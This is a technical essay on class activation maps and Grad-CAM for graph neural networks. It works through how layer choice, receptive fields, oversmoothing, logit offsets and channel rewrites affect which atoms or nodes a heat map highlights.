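Grad-CAM can score any layer, whereas CAM can only score the last one. An activation from an early layer reflects a smaller neighbourhood, so its score is more specific to the atom itself. But the gradient must then approximate more of the network, because more layers lie between the activation and the logit. At layer 0, gradient-times-activation is the same as gradient times input.

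Pope and colleagues also average the maps from all layers, and Jaume and colleagues do the same with their three layers to get smoother scores. Both apply ReLU before averaging, so a node that scores 1 at one layer and −1 at each of two others gets a positive score of 0.33, although the average of its signed scores is −0.33. A layer with large scores can also dominate the average. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues average across layers without ReLU, which at least allows positive and negative scores to cancel.

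For images, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose choosing layers by the size of the object. Later layers of an image network usually have coarser grids, and a map can't show anything smaller than one grid cell. They estimate that combining layers starts to help when the object covers fewer than about four cells. In their tests, combining layers put the map's peak on the object more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. This reasoning doesn't carry over to most graph networks, which keep one activation vector per node at every layer. Their later maps therefore have as many nodes as their early ones, though each score mixes information from a wider area. The four-cell rule might still be relevant to networks such as DiffPool, which merge nodes between layers.

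### Scores for edges

Chemists may want a score for a bond rather than an atom. Kasanishi and colleagues treat an edge as a channel for messages between its two end nodes. They compute a node-averaged Grad-CAM score for the message that each end node sends, and add the two scores to score the edge.

Using the path's last-layer scores in place of the message scores gives edge A–B a score of 1, B–C a score of −0.5 and C–D a score of 0. The total is 0.5 rather than 1 because B and C each count twice. An edge's score also depends only on its two ends, so a bond between two high-scoring atoms gets a high score even if cutting it would not change the prediction.

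Some networks hold activations for edges as well as nodes, and gradient-times-activation can score those edges directly. Sanchez-Lengeling et al. and Rao et al. needed scores for atoms, so they split each edge's score equally between its two end nodes. This preserves the total, but a reader of the map can't tell whether an atom's score came from the atom or from its bonds.

### Predicting quantities

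Many chemical networks predict a number instead of a class. Grad-CAM then uses the gradient of that number, and a negative score means that the atom lowers the prediction. Ji therefore drops the ReLU, which would set negative scores to zero. In one of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' tasks, the network predicts how a molecule divides between water and octanol. The labels come from a chemical model that assigns a fixed contribution to each type of atom. Some of these contributions are negative, and a map with the ReLU could not recover them.

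Zero often has no special meaning on these scales. Switching from moles to millimoles per litre adds 3 to every solubility on a base-10 logarithmic scale without changing any gradient. The node scores stay the same, so they can't add up to the prediction in both units and only make sense relative to some reference value.

Ji used the network's output for all-zero activations as the reference, and gave two reasons for the very large gap that remained. The gradient describes the network at only one point, and all-zero activations are probably unlike any that occurred during training.

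Ji's formula for comparing two molecules with the same core reveals another difficulty. If a core atom has activation F and channel weight α in the first molecule, and F′ and α′ in the second, its score in that channel changes by

αF − α′F′ = α(F − F′) + (α − α′)F′

The first term comes from the change in the atom's activation, which may occur because message passing carries information from the new fragment. The second comes from the change in the gradient-based weight. If that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the score falls from 1 to 0.2 even if the activation stays at 2. With CAM and a sum readout, the second term is always zero because the output weights are the same for every molecule.

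### Classifying single nodes

Some graph neural networks classify each node of one large graph, such as each paper in a citation network. With a linear head, the logit of the target node v is Σ_k w_k^c F_(k,v), plus any bias, so the gradient at the last layer is zero at every other node. Gradient-times-activation can therefore give a nonzero score only to the target. These scores are correct but don't show which neighbours influenced the classification. Including nodes up to two steps away requires scoring the activations from two layers earlier.

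The averaged formula instead gives channel weights of w_k^c/N, so each node's score is its own logit for the class, without the bias, divided by N. The map of a citation network would highlight papers that the network assigns to the same class as the target, including papers with no connection to it. Using an earlier layer doesn't solve this, because the averaged weights still apply to every node in the graph.

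Kasanishi and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared their averaged Grad-CAM with plain gradients, which they computed separately for the nodes at each end of an edge. In one test, they attached 80 small "house" shapes to an artificial graph of 300 nodes and tried to find the edges of the house that contained the target node. Grad-CAM recovered 20% of them, random scores 15% and plain gradients 91%. On a real citation network, they removed the five highest-scoring edges one at a time and added up the drops in the output. The total was 0.21 for Grad-CAM, 0.18 for random scores and 1.78 for plain gradients. But when the task was to classify whole molecules, Grad-CAM did better than plain gradients.

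Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that scoring each edge independently hurts both methods, but this can't explain such a wide gap between the two. Grad-CAM's averaging over the whole graph is a more likely cause, since it can give high scores to edges too far away to affect the target. But Grad-CAM also multiplies by the activations, which plain gradients do not, so the comparison doesn't show which difference causes the gap. Running gradient-times-activation on the same tasks would separate the two effects.

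## Why a highlighted node may not be the cause

CAM, and Grad-CAM at the last layer, score each node using the final activations stored in its row of the table. After L layers, these activations can depend on the input features of every node within L steps, which researchers call the receptive field. A highlighted atom may therefore score highly because of the features of nearby atoms rather than its own features, such as its element. Most people who see the highlight will conclude that the atom itself made the network favour the class, because they assume that its activations reflect only its own features.

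Pope and colleagues describe CAM as finding features at the last convolutional layer rather than in the input. They see this as a strength because later features tend to be more meaningful (in images, faces instead of edges). It becomes a problem when someone reads the map as describing individual atoms.

### A nitrogen atom that scores zero

In this example, a network with a single layer classifies the chain C–N–C. The layer counts each atom's nitrogen neighbours and has no self-connections, so an atom doesn't count itself. The readout is a sum and the output weight is 1, so the logit is 2. The last two columns of the table give the logit after blanking or deleting a single atom. Blanking sets the atom's input features to zero but keeps its bonds, while deleting removes the atom and its bonds.

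| Atom | CAM score | Logit if blanked | Logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left carbon | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right carbon | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The map highlights both carbons and leaves the nitrogen blank, yet only the nitrogen's features affect the prediction. Replacing a highlighted carbon with an oxygen would leave the logit at 2.

The scores are still correct as CAM defines them. They add up to the logit, and both versions of Grad-CAM give the same map. HiResCAM, which avoided Grad-CAM's error in the image experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, wouldn't help here. The output uses both carbons' activations in full, but the information in those activations came from the nitrogen, and reweighting the final activations can't correct this.

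The carbons still matter, since deleting one halves the logit. The network can count the nitrogen only if it has neighboring atoms, but these can be any element. So whether a carbon is a cause depends on whether we mean its features or its presence.

### Self-connections and more layers

Self-connections let an atom's own features reach its final activation as well. If each atom's score is the number of nitrogens among itself and its neighbours, all three atoms score 1 and the map is flat. With the normalised matrix V from the graph convolution formula, the carbons still score higher, at 0.41 each compared with 0.33 for the nitrogen.

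The next table adds more layers of this kind, each with one channel and a weight of 1. It also includes a chain with the nitrogen at the end.

| Layers | Scores for C–N–C | Scores for N–C–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.50, 0.41, 0 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.44, 0.34 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.29 |

After ten layers, the middle atom scores highest in both chains, whether or not it is the nitrogen. The nitrogen in C–N–C gets the top score only because it has two neighbours.

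Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) analysed this mixing in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They measure the influence of node y on node x by adding up the absolute derivatives of x's final activation with respect to y's input features, then scale the influences on x so that they sum to 1. For a network that averages over neighbours, they prove that the expected influence of y equals the chance that an L-step random walk from x ends at y. The proof assumes that every path through the ReLU units is active with the same probability, but the patterns they found in trained networks were close to the prediction.

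For the path A–B–C–D and three layers, the random walk from A gives influences of 35% for A, 40% for B, 19% for C and 6% for D. In a three-layer network such as Pope and colleagues', we expect B's features to affect A's score slightly more than A's own features do.

Influence mixes much faster in some graphs than in others. In an expander, a graph in which every part has many links to the rest, influence becomes almost uniform after a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. In tree-like graphs, it stays local for longer. Molecules are fairly tree-like, unlike densely linked brain networks, so the same number of layers probably blurs a brain network's map more. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the mixing because they act like a random walk that often stays at the same node.

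### Oversmoothing

The extreme case is oversmoothing, in which node activations become more and more alike as layers are added. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) proves that this happens exponentially fast in a graph convolutional network whose weights meet a condition that depends on the graph's structure. In the limit, a node's activations depend only on how many neighbours it has (its degree) and which connected part of the graph it is in. A heat map of such a network would be a map of node degrees, as in the ten-layer rows above.

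But trained networks need not reach this state. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, point out that many demonstrations used untrained weights and that no one has proved collapse is inevitable under realistic training. They also show that the usual measure can mislead. In their graph convolutional network, the differences between neighbours' activations shrank with depth, but doubling the weights made them grow. Relative to the size of the activations, the differences hardly changed in either case. Software usually rescales a heat map, so its appearance depends only on these relative differences, and shrinking all the activations uniformly would not change it.

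*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) reports that trained graph convolutional networks can overcome oversmoothing if standard techniques such as residual connections and batch normalisation keep the activations from collapsing to zero. But Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, note that typical networks already perform worse at about 10 layers, and argue that the common measures detect the problem only in much deeper ones. Complete oversmoothing is unlikely to be the main worry in a three-layer molecular classifier, where ordinary mixing between neighbouring atoms is enough to move a score from one atom to the next.

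### Nodes that the network can't distinguish

The two carbons in C–N–C must get the same score because they have the same features and surroundings. This is harmless, since the chain is symmetric. But message passing also gives identical activations to some nodes that play different roles. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows that message-passing networks are at best as good as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test at telling graphs apart. The test labels each node by its features, then repeatedly relabels it according to its own label and the collection of its neighbours' labels. Nodes that still share a label after L rounds have the same activation after L layers, and therefore the same CAM score.

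For example, decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbons, but decalin consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. If the features record only the element and the number of hydrogens, every carbon in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same label in every round. A network of this kind therefore gives both molecules the same logit and the same scores, so its map can't show which ring size is present.

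Ring size is also hard to detect in practice. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained several networks on 50,000 real molecules. The best macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally) was 99.9% for detecting phosphorus, but only 70% for detecting rings of more than six atoms. The limits of message passing are one likely reason, though it may also matter that under 6% of the molecules have such rings.

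### Evidence that belongs to no node

Some networks keep a global context vector that summarises the whole graph and feeds into every node's update, so each node's receptive field covers the entire graph however few layers there are. Suppose this vector holds the number of nitrogens in a molecule, and the last layer copies that number to every atom. If the molecule has only one nitrogen, an atom twenty bonds away scores 1, the same as the nitrogen itself. If the classifier head also takes the context vector as a direct input, the map omits that input's contribution to the logit, which acts like a bias that varies between molecules.

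Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues leave global features out of their attributions for this reason, comparing these features to a bias term for the graph. They suspect that the context vector mixes up information needed for node scores, which may help explain the erratic results they got for Graph Nets, the network type that has this vector.

### Absence, counts and connections

For some classes, even a perfect method has no obvious node to highlight. A network for the class "contains no nitrogen" might have a bias of 1, with each nitrogen adding −2 to the logit and each carbon adding nothing. For propane, C–C–C, every atom scores zero and the logit of 1 comes entirely from the bias.

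Proszewska and colleagues include this case in their benchmark. Almost 98% of the molecules in their boron task contain no boron, and for these they count an explanation as correct only if no atom's score is an outlier by a standard statistical rule. The usual accuracy measure, attribution AUROC, can't be computed for these molecules because there are no correct atoms to rank above the others, so a benchmark that relies on it alone would miss any false highlights in them.

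A flat map is correct when a classifier relies on the absence of a feature, but it doesn't show which absent feature mattered. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. By its definition, a unit encodes the absence of a feature if adding that feature to the input lowers the unit's activation. A network might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout, but that snout isn't in a photograph of the setter, so no attribution method can highlight it. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds and look for negative scores.

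The same approach should work with CAM on graphs, provided the map keeps negative scores. If we score the "no nitrogen" class on a molecule that contains nitrogen, the nitrogen gets −2, which ReLU would set to zero. Hesse and colleagues caution that attributions can be noisy, so a negative score isn't proof by itself.

Classes defined by a count cause a different problem, because the map doesn't show whether any one of the counted structures is necessary for the prediction. Suppose the class is "more than four rings", each ring contributes 1 to the logit and the bias is −4.5. A molecule with five rings has a logit of 0.5, and deleting any one ring reverses the prediction. A molecule with six rings has a logit of 1.5, and no single deletion reverses it. Each ring scores 1 in both molecules, so the reader also needs the bias and the total to tell the two cases apart.

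If the class depends on whether a nitrogen and an oxygen are bonded to each other, highlighting both atoms doesn't show that the bond matters, because the same two atoms could be present several bonds apart. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) make the general objection that node scores don't show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections.

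### When a neighbourhood reading is enough

These maps can still be useful because, in a plain message-passing network with no global vector, a high score guarantees that the evidence came from within L steps of the node. A chemist who sees two highlighted carbons in a 40-atom drug will look at that part of the molecule and find the nitrogen between them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* defends CAM for images in the same way.

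This is enough for deciding which part of the graph to examine, if the receptive field is small compared with the graph. On a long chain, three layers cover seven atoms. In a graph where every node has ten neighbours, two layers can cover up to 101 nodes, which would be most of a 116-region brain network. The reading also remains useful when the highlight is slightly displaced, such as when two networks make identical predictions but store the evidence one bond apart.

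Highlighting a region makes most sense when the label means that the graph contains a certain structure. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) formalizes this for classifiers that check only whether some pattern exists. For these classifiers, the smallest subgraph containing the pattern is also a minimal sufficient explanation, meaning that it guarantees the prediction and no smaller part of it would. A label that means a structure is absent has no such subgraph. If the label means that a molecule contains no nitrogen, for example, no part of the molecule can guarantee it, because a nitrogen atom anywhere else would change the answer.

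If a node's score only shows that its neighbourhood matters, it is too coarse for choosing which atom to replace. It also can't support a claim about one node in a group, such as that one brain region caused the prediction rather than the region next to it.

### Tracing scores back to the inputs

We can find which nodes' features mattered by continuing the attribution down to the input. In the first C–N–C example, raising the nitrogen's feature by 1 raises the logit by 2, so gradient times input assigns 2 to the nitrogen and 0 to the carbons. Excitation backpropagation also attributes the prediction to the nitrogen, because it assigns half of its probability to each carbon's final activation and then passes both halves down to the nitrogen.

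The drawback is that the attribution must now pass through every nonlinear layer. Schnake and colleagues note that gradients become noisy in deep networks. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) describes how the error signals sent backward through a deep graph network during training also become smoother on the way from the output to the input. Attribution gradients take the same route, so they may lose the differences between nodes as well.

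Input features aren't always purely local, either. For example, an atom's hybridisation and valence depend on its bonds. An input attribution also assigns the carbons a score of zero, although deleting one of them halves the logit.

### Following paths through the layers

Path-based methods record where the evidence started and where it ended up. *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* (Xie and Lu, 2019) does this for networks that classify papers in a citation graph. It lists every active path from an input node to the target and adds up the paths' contributions, including those of paths that leave the target, pass through a neighbour and return.

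Schnake and colleagues' method, GNN-LRP, scores walks. A walk names one node per layer, from the input to the last layer, and each step follows an edge or a self-connection. The method starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. If channel k at node K has relevance R_k, the part that goes to channel j at node J is

R_(j→k) = R_k × V_(J,K) F_j ŵ_(j,k) / (the sum of V F ŵ over all channels of all nodes that feed into K)

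where F_j is the activation of channel j and ŵ = w + γ max(0, w). A larger γ favours positive weights and makes the result less noisy. To score one walk, we keep only the relevance that goes to the next node on it. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores of all the walks add up to the output.

In the first C–N–C example, only two walks have nonzero scores, one from the nitrogen to each carbon, and each scores 1. Adding up the scores by the walks' last node gives the CAM map, with 1 for each carbon, while adding up the same scores by first node gives the nitrogen 2.

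Schnake and colleagues tested whether this extra detail helps. They built up each graph node by node, in the order given by an explanation, and averaged the network's output along the way. A higher average means that the explanation ranked the important nodes earlier. On artificial graphs with one type of network, GNN-LRP averaged 3.92 and random order 1.39. When only single nodes were scored, gradient times input averaged 2.96 and GNN-LRP's division rule averaged 3.60, so most of GNN-LRP's gain over gradient times input came from the rule rather than the walks. For predicting a molecule's energy, the walks added little (10.47 against 10.39), and GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP at explaining the sentiment classification of sentences.

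The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. With self-connections, the four-node path has 10 walks for one layer, 26 for two and 68 for three, and a full GNN-LRP explanation needs a separate pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) searches only for the highest-scoring walks, which takes polynomial time. The search is exact for walks through individual channels but approximate for walks through nodes.

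He and colleagues give an exact algorithm for finding the best walk through nodes, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and the size of the graph. It doesn't cover networks with skip connections. They tested it on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, where a four-layer network had to predict how far each node was from the nearest infected one. They used only nodes with a single shortest path, so that each had one correct answer. The algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for the approximate search, in about the same time.

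In the same paper, He et al. trace the evidence with less computation by giving every edge a separate weight in each layer and taking the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In a linear network, this gradient equals the drop in the output when we cut the edge in that layer alone, and the gradients for any one layer add up to the whole output. In the C–N–C example, each edge from the nitrogen to a carbon gets a gradient of 1. With ReLU units, the gradients add up to the output only in expectation, and only if each unit is active independently with the same probability. In their experiments with trained ReLU networks, the gradients still agreed closely with the results of cutting edges layer by layer.

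But removing a bond from a molecule removes it from every layer of the network at once. A walk may use the same bond more than once, so even a linear network's output doesn't change linearly with the bond's weight. He and colleagues checked this by gradually lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in all layers together. In the networks that classified whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign as its weight fell.

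## Why identical predictions can come with different maps

Two networks can give every molecule the same class probabilities and still produce different heat maps. CAM and Grad-CAM score nodes using a network's internal activations, and many changes to these activations and the output weights leave every prediction the same. The table shows four exact rewrites of the example network for the path A–B–C–D, which are hand-worked examples, not published results. The difference map is the signed map for class 1 minus the signed map for class 0. The probability of class 1 is 0.88 in every row.

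| Network | Class 1 scores (A, B, C, D) | Class 1 bias | Difference map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 0, −2, 2 | 0 | 8, 0, −4, 4 |
| Same weights added to both classes | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0 | 8, 0, −4, 4 |
| Activations moved to neighbours | 0, 3, 2, −1 | 0 | 0, 6, 4, −2 |
| Channel 1 raised by 3 | 7, 3, 1, 5 | −3 | 14, 6, 2, 10 |
| Channels remixed | 4, 0, −2, 2 | 0 | 8, 0, −4, 4 |

### Adding the same weights to every class

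Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Adding (0, 2) to the output weights of both classes raises both logits equally. The weights of class 1 change from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and those of class 0 from (−1, 1) to (−1, 3). The logits rise from 1 and −1 to 3 and 1, so their difference is still 2.

Node C's score for class 1 goes from −2 to 2, so C, which looked like evidence against class 1, now looks like evidence for it. B rises from 0 to 4 and ties with A. If we add (−1, 1) instead, the weights of class 1 become zero and its map is blank, although the network still predicts class 1.

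The difference map stays the same because the extra weights add the same amount to a node's scores for both classes. C now scores 2 for class 1 and 6 for class 0, so the difference is still 4 in favor of class 0. A classifier with a single sigmoid output doesn't have this ambiguity, because its one logit corresponds to the difference between two softmax logits. Its signed map is therefore already a difference map.

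Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the added term can be any function of the input, and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard image network, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The predictions stayed the same, but Grad-CAM now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the target class was a soccer ball or a maze. When they used the gradients of the probabilities instead, adding the term did not change the maps.

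The weights of an ordinarily trained network can also contain such a common part. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the sum of a channel's output weights over all classes keeps its initial value when training takes infinitely small steps. With two classes, the training gradients of the two weights are always equal and opposite, so the sum also stays fixed under Adam, the optimiser that Pope and colleagues used, provided there is no weight decay. Part of a logit-based map then comes from the random initial weights. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, gradually removes the common part and leaves two classes with opposite weights, as in the original example.

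The effect is small if training has moved the weights far from their starting values. In Pope and colleagues' networks, CAM almost never highlighted the same nodes for both classes, which suggests that the common part was small there.

Srinivas and Fleuret also try to explain why logit gradients usually look sensible even though they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a logit partly measures how typical an input is of its class. Gradient maps improved when they trained image networks to fit this interpretation more closely, and deteriorated when they made the fit worse. If the same is true of molecules, an atom might score highly because it is typical of the training data, even if it does little to separate the classes.

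### Logits, probabilities and difference maps

Taking the gradient of the probability removes the ambiguity. Cai proves that the resulting Grad-CAM map, before ReLU, is

E_c^prob = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k (E_c − E_k)

where E_c is the signed logit-based map for class c and p_c is the probability of that class. The map is a weighted sum of difference maps, so anything common to all classes cancels. With two classes, it is the difference map times p(1 − p).

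But using probabilities brings back the saturation problem at high confidence. In one of Cai's examples, an image network identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour probabilities because training compares them with the labels, though they accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of the shrinking gradients.

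They also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw barely any difference for Grad-CAM. Rescaling removes any difference, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and p is the same positive number for the whole map. Cai proposes using the sum of the logit and the log probability. This keeps the map from fading but brings back the ambiguity, because the sum includes a complete logit-based map. Adding (0, 2) to both classes' weights would still raise the scores of B and C.

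The log-odds of the class, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), avoid both problems. Dividing Cai's formula by p_c(1 − p_c) gives the map

Σ_(k≠c) [p_k / (1 − p_c)] (E_c − E_k)

The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so high confidence alone doesn't make the map fade. With two classes, the log-odds map is the difference map. With more, it mainly compares the chosen class with the other classes that have the highest logits. To avoid rounding errors at high confidence, software can compute the log-odds from the logits as y^c − log Σ_(k≠c) exp(y^k).

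### Moving activations to neighbouring nodes

Difference maps don't help if the activations move between nodes. Suppose an extra step before the readout divides each node's final activation equally among its neighbours, leaving none at the node itself. The step multiplies the table of activations by a matrix whose entry for nodes i and j is 1/d_j if they are linked and 0 otherwise, where d_j is the number of j's neighbours. This matrix is the adjacency matrix times the inverse of the degree matrix. If every node in the graph has at least one neighbour, each column of the matrix adds up to 1, so the channel means, and therefore the logits, stay the same.

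In the example, A's score of 4 moves to B, and D's score of 2 moves to C. C's score of −2 splits equally between B and D, and B's score is 0, so it adds nothing to its neighbors. The new scores for A, B, C and D are 0, 3, 2 and −1, so B now has the highest score instead of A.

The final activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a second ReLU after the extra step would change nothing. The result is therefore an ordinary message-passing network with one more layer. A more extreme version of the step gives every node the average activation of the whole graph. Every node then scores 1, so the map is flat, but the logits don't change.

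We can recover the original map by applying Grad-CAM one layer earlier. Because the columns add up to 1, each node's gradient there is the same as it was at the original last layer. But this works only if we know which layer only moves activations around. In a trained network, each layer usually both moves activations and computes new features, so it may not be clear which layer to apply Grad-CAM to.

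### Shifting the zero point

Raising channel 1 by 3 at every node leaves the logits unchanged if we also set the bias of class 1 to −3 and that of class 0 to 3. The class 1 scores become 7, 3, 1 and 5. The ranking of the nodes and the gaps between their scores stay the same, but all four nodes now seem to support class 1. The clipped map for class 0, which previously highlighted C, is now blank because all its scores are negative. If we raise channel 2 by 3 instead, the class 1 scores become 1, −3, −5 and −1, and only A remains after clipping.

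All these maps satisfy completeness, which doesn't determine how much of the logit belongs to the nodes and how much to the bias.

The same problem affects input features. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues compared two networks for handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to compensate. The networks had the same weights and made the same predictions. Plain gradients gave identical maps, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline and identical ones with a black image as the baseline, because the black image shifted with the data. CAM multiplies weights by activations, so it is sensitive to shifts just as gradient times input is.

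Choosing a baseline also works for CAM. We can subtract a baseline value from each channel, such as its average over the training set, and move the difference into the bias. Suppose both averages are 1 in the original network. Raising channel 1 by 3 changes its average to 4, and the adjusted scores are 4, 0, −2 and 2 in both networks. The signs then show whether a node counts for or against the class compared with an average node. A different baseline would give different signs, so authors need to state which one they used.

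Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, used an offset as a deliberate attack. They added a channel with a constant value of 100 to the last convolutional layer of an image network, gave it large output weights and corrected the biases. Grad-CAM then produced a flat map for every image. Accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, a difference they attribute to rounding. In a subtler version, the maps looked normal unless the image contained a certain sticker, in which case they highlighted the sticker. The researchers say that Grad-CAM remains useful for normally trained networks, but that it is hard to rule out ordinary training producing a misleading network by accident.

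### Remixing the channels

Networks trained from different random starts usually store features in different channels. This alone doesn't change a class activation map. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix R and every class's output weights by the inverse of R, R and its inverse cancel in each node's score. Two simple cases are reordering the channels along with their weights, and multiplying a channel by 10 and its weights by 0.1. Grad-CAM scores at the last layer don't change either, because the gradients are also multiplied by the inverse of R.

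Some variants of Grad-CAM lose this stability because they apply ReLU to each channel before summing them. GradCAM-E, which Cai tested, is one example. In the original network, B receives 2 from channel 1 and −2 from channel 2, so applying ReLU to each channel separately gives B a positive score. A second network replaces channel 1 with the difference between the two channels, keeps channel 2, and changes the class 1 weights to (1, 0). B then receives 0 from both channels, so its GradCAM-E score is zero. CAM gives B a score of zero in both networks.

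### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues propose a general rule, which they call implementation invariance, that an attribution method should give identical attributions for two networks that have the same output for every input. They argue that the definition of attribution does not refer to how the network computes its output. A network with more parameters than it needs may also reach either of two equivalent settings of those parameters, depending on where training starts, and they consider it undesirable for the attributions to depend on which setting it reaches.

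Input gradients and integrated gradients give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the approach behind GNN-LRP, can give different ones. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the functions ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which are equal for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both functions, but the attributions from relevance propagation differ between the two.

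Viering and colleagues state that Grad-CAM violates the rule, and the example network shows that CAM does too. Adding the same weights to both classes changes the logits but not the probabilities, so it demonstrates a violation only if we define the output as the probabilities. Shifting a channel or moving activations to neighbours leaves the logits unchanged as well.

Researchers can look for the problem by retraining a model. Tseng and colleagues trained one from several random starts and measured how much the importance scores overlapped, according to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which classes this as a test of implementation invariance. But retrained networks rarely make exactly the same predictions, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what they learned. Exact rewrites like those in the table would isolate the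 disagreement that comes from the method.

### Should a map describe the mechanism?

One reply is that a map should describe how the network computes its prediction, so different computations should have different maps. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that counterexamples of this kind assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this assumption is sound.

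Two systems can make identical predictions through different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two systems that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with identical answers and confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule. Changing one stored answer need not affect any other, while changing the rule affects many answers at once. The paper adds that such a comparison must specify which parts of the implementation can change and which constraints stay fixed.

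We can test the reply on the example network by setting one node's final activation to zero and keeping the other three. The reply is correct when activations have moved to neighbours. Removing B's activation leaves the logit of class 1 at 1 in the original network but lowers it to 0.25 in the rewritten one, so the new map correctly shows that the readout depends on the activation at B. However, the two networks respond identically to any change in the input features, so a chemist deciding which atom to replace should make the same choice with either network.

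The reply doesn't work for the weights added to both classes. Removing C's activation raises the probability of class 1 from 0.88 to 0.95 in both networks. In the rewritten network, C has a positive score for class 1 because removing its activation lowers the logit of class 1 from 3 to 2.5. But the logit of class 0 falls further, from 1 to −0.5, so the positive score misleadingly suggests that C makes class 1 more likely.

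For the shifted channel, the effect of removing D depends on what counts as removal. Setting D's activation to zero lowers the class 1 logit by 0.5 in the original network and by 1.25 in the shifted one. But a value of 3 in channel 1 of the shifted network corresponds to 0 in the original, and setting D to that value lowers the logit by 0.5 in both, so the maps differ only because their scores are measured from different zero points.

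The reply justifies some differences between maps, but only if we read the maps as describing stored activations. Even then, there may be no single correct description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues showing that a circuit in a network can have several interpretations, and that different circuits can share the same one.

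Jacovi and Goldberg expect counterexamples to be found for every explanation method, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks. This seems sensible for CAM, because the examples prove that its maps can differ even when predictions are identical, but don't show how often this happens in trained graph networks.

### Scaling, thresholds and colours

Display choices can change a map even when the network and the scores are fixed. Dividing the clipped scores by the largest one gives A, B, C and D values of 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 in the original network, but 1, 0.43, 0.14 and 0.71 after the shift in channel 1. Stretching the signed scores instead, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.67 in both networks. The shift doesn't affect the stretched map, but a reader can no longer see where zero was. Stretching also exaggerates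 small differences, so a molecule whose atoms all score between 1.00 and 1.01 gets the full range of colours.

A colour scale with a neutral middle can also mislead. The original scores run from −2 to 4, so if the software fits the scale to this range, the neutral colour falls at 1, and B, with a score of zero, appears as mild evidence against the class. A scale that extends equally far on either side of zero prevents this. Using the same scale for every molecule also makes colours comparable between molecules, though one extreme atom can make all the others look pale.

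Thresholds matter most when researchers extract substructures. Pope and colleagues selected all nodes with scores above 0 and treated each connected group of them as a candidate substructure. In the original example, this rule gives two separate nodes, A and D. It gives the pair B–C after activations move to neighbours, and the whole path after either of the other two changes to the scores. A search for functional groups could therefore return three different answers from networks with identical predictions.

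Pope and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 in their occlusion test. They scaled each molecule's scores to sum to 1 across both classes, so this fixed threshold is stricter for larger graphs. If one class has all the score and it is spread evenly, each node gets 0.02 in a graph of 50 nodes, which is above the threshold, and 0.005 in a graph of 200, which is below it.

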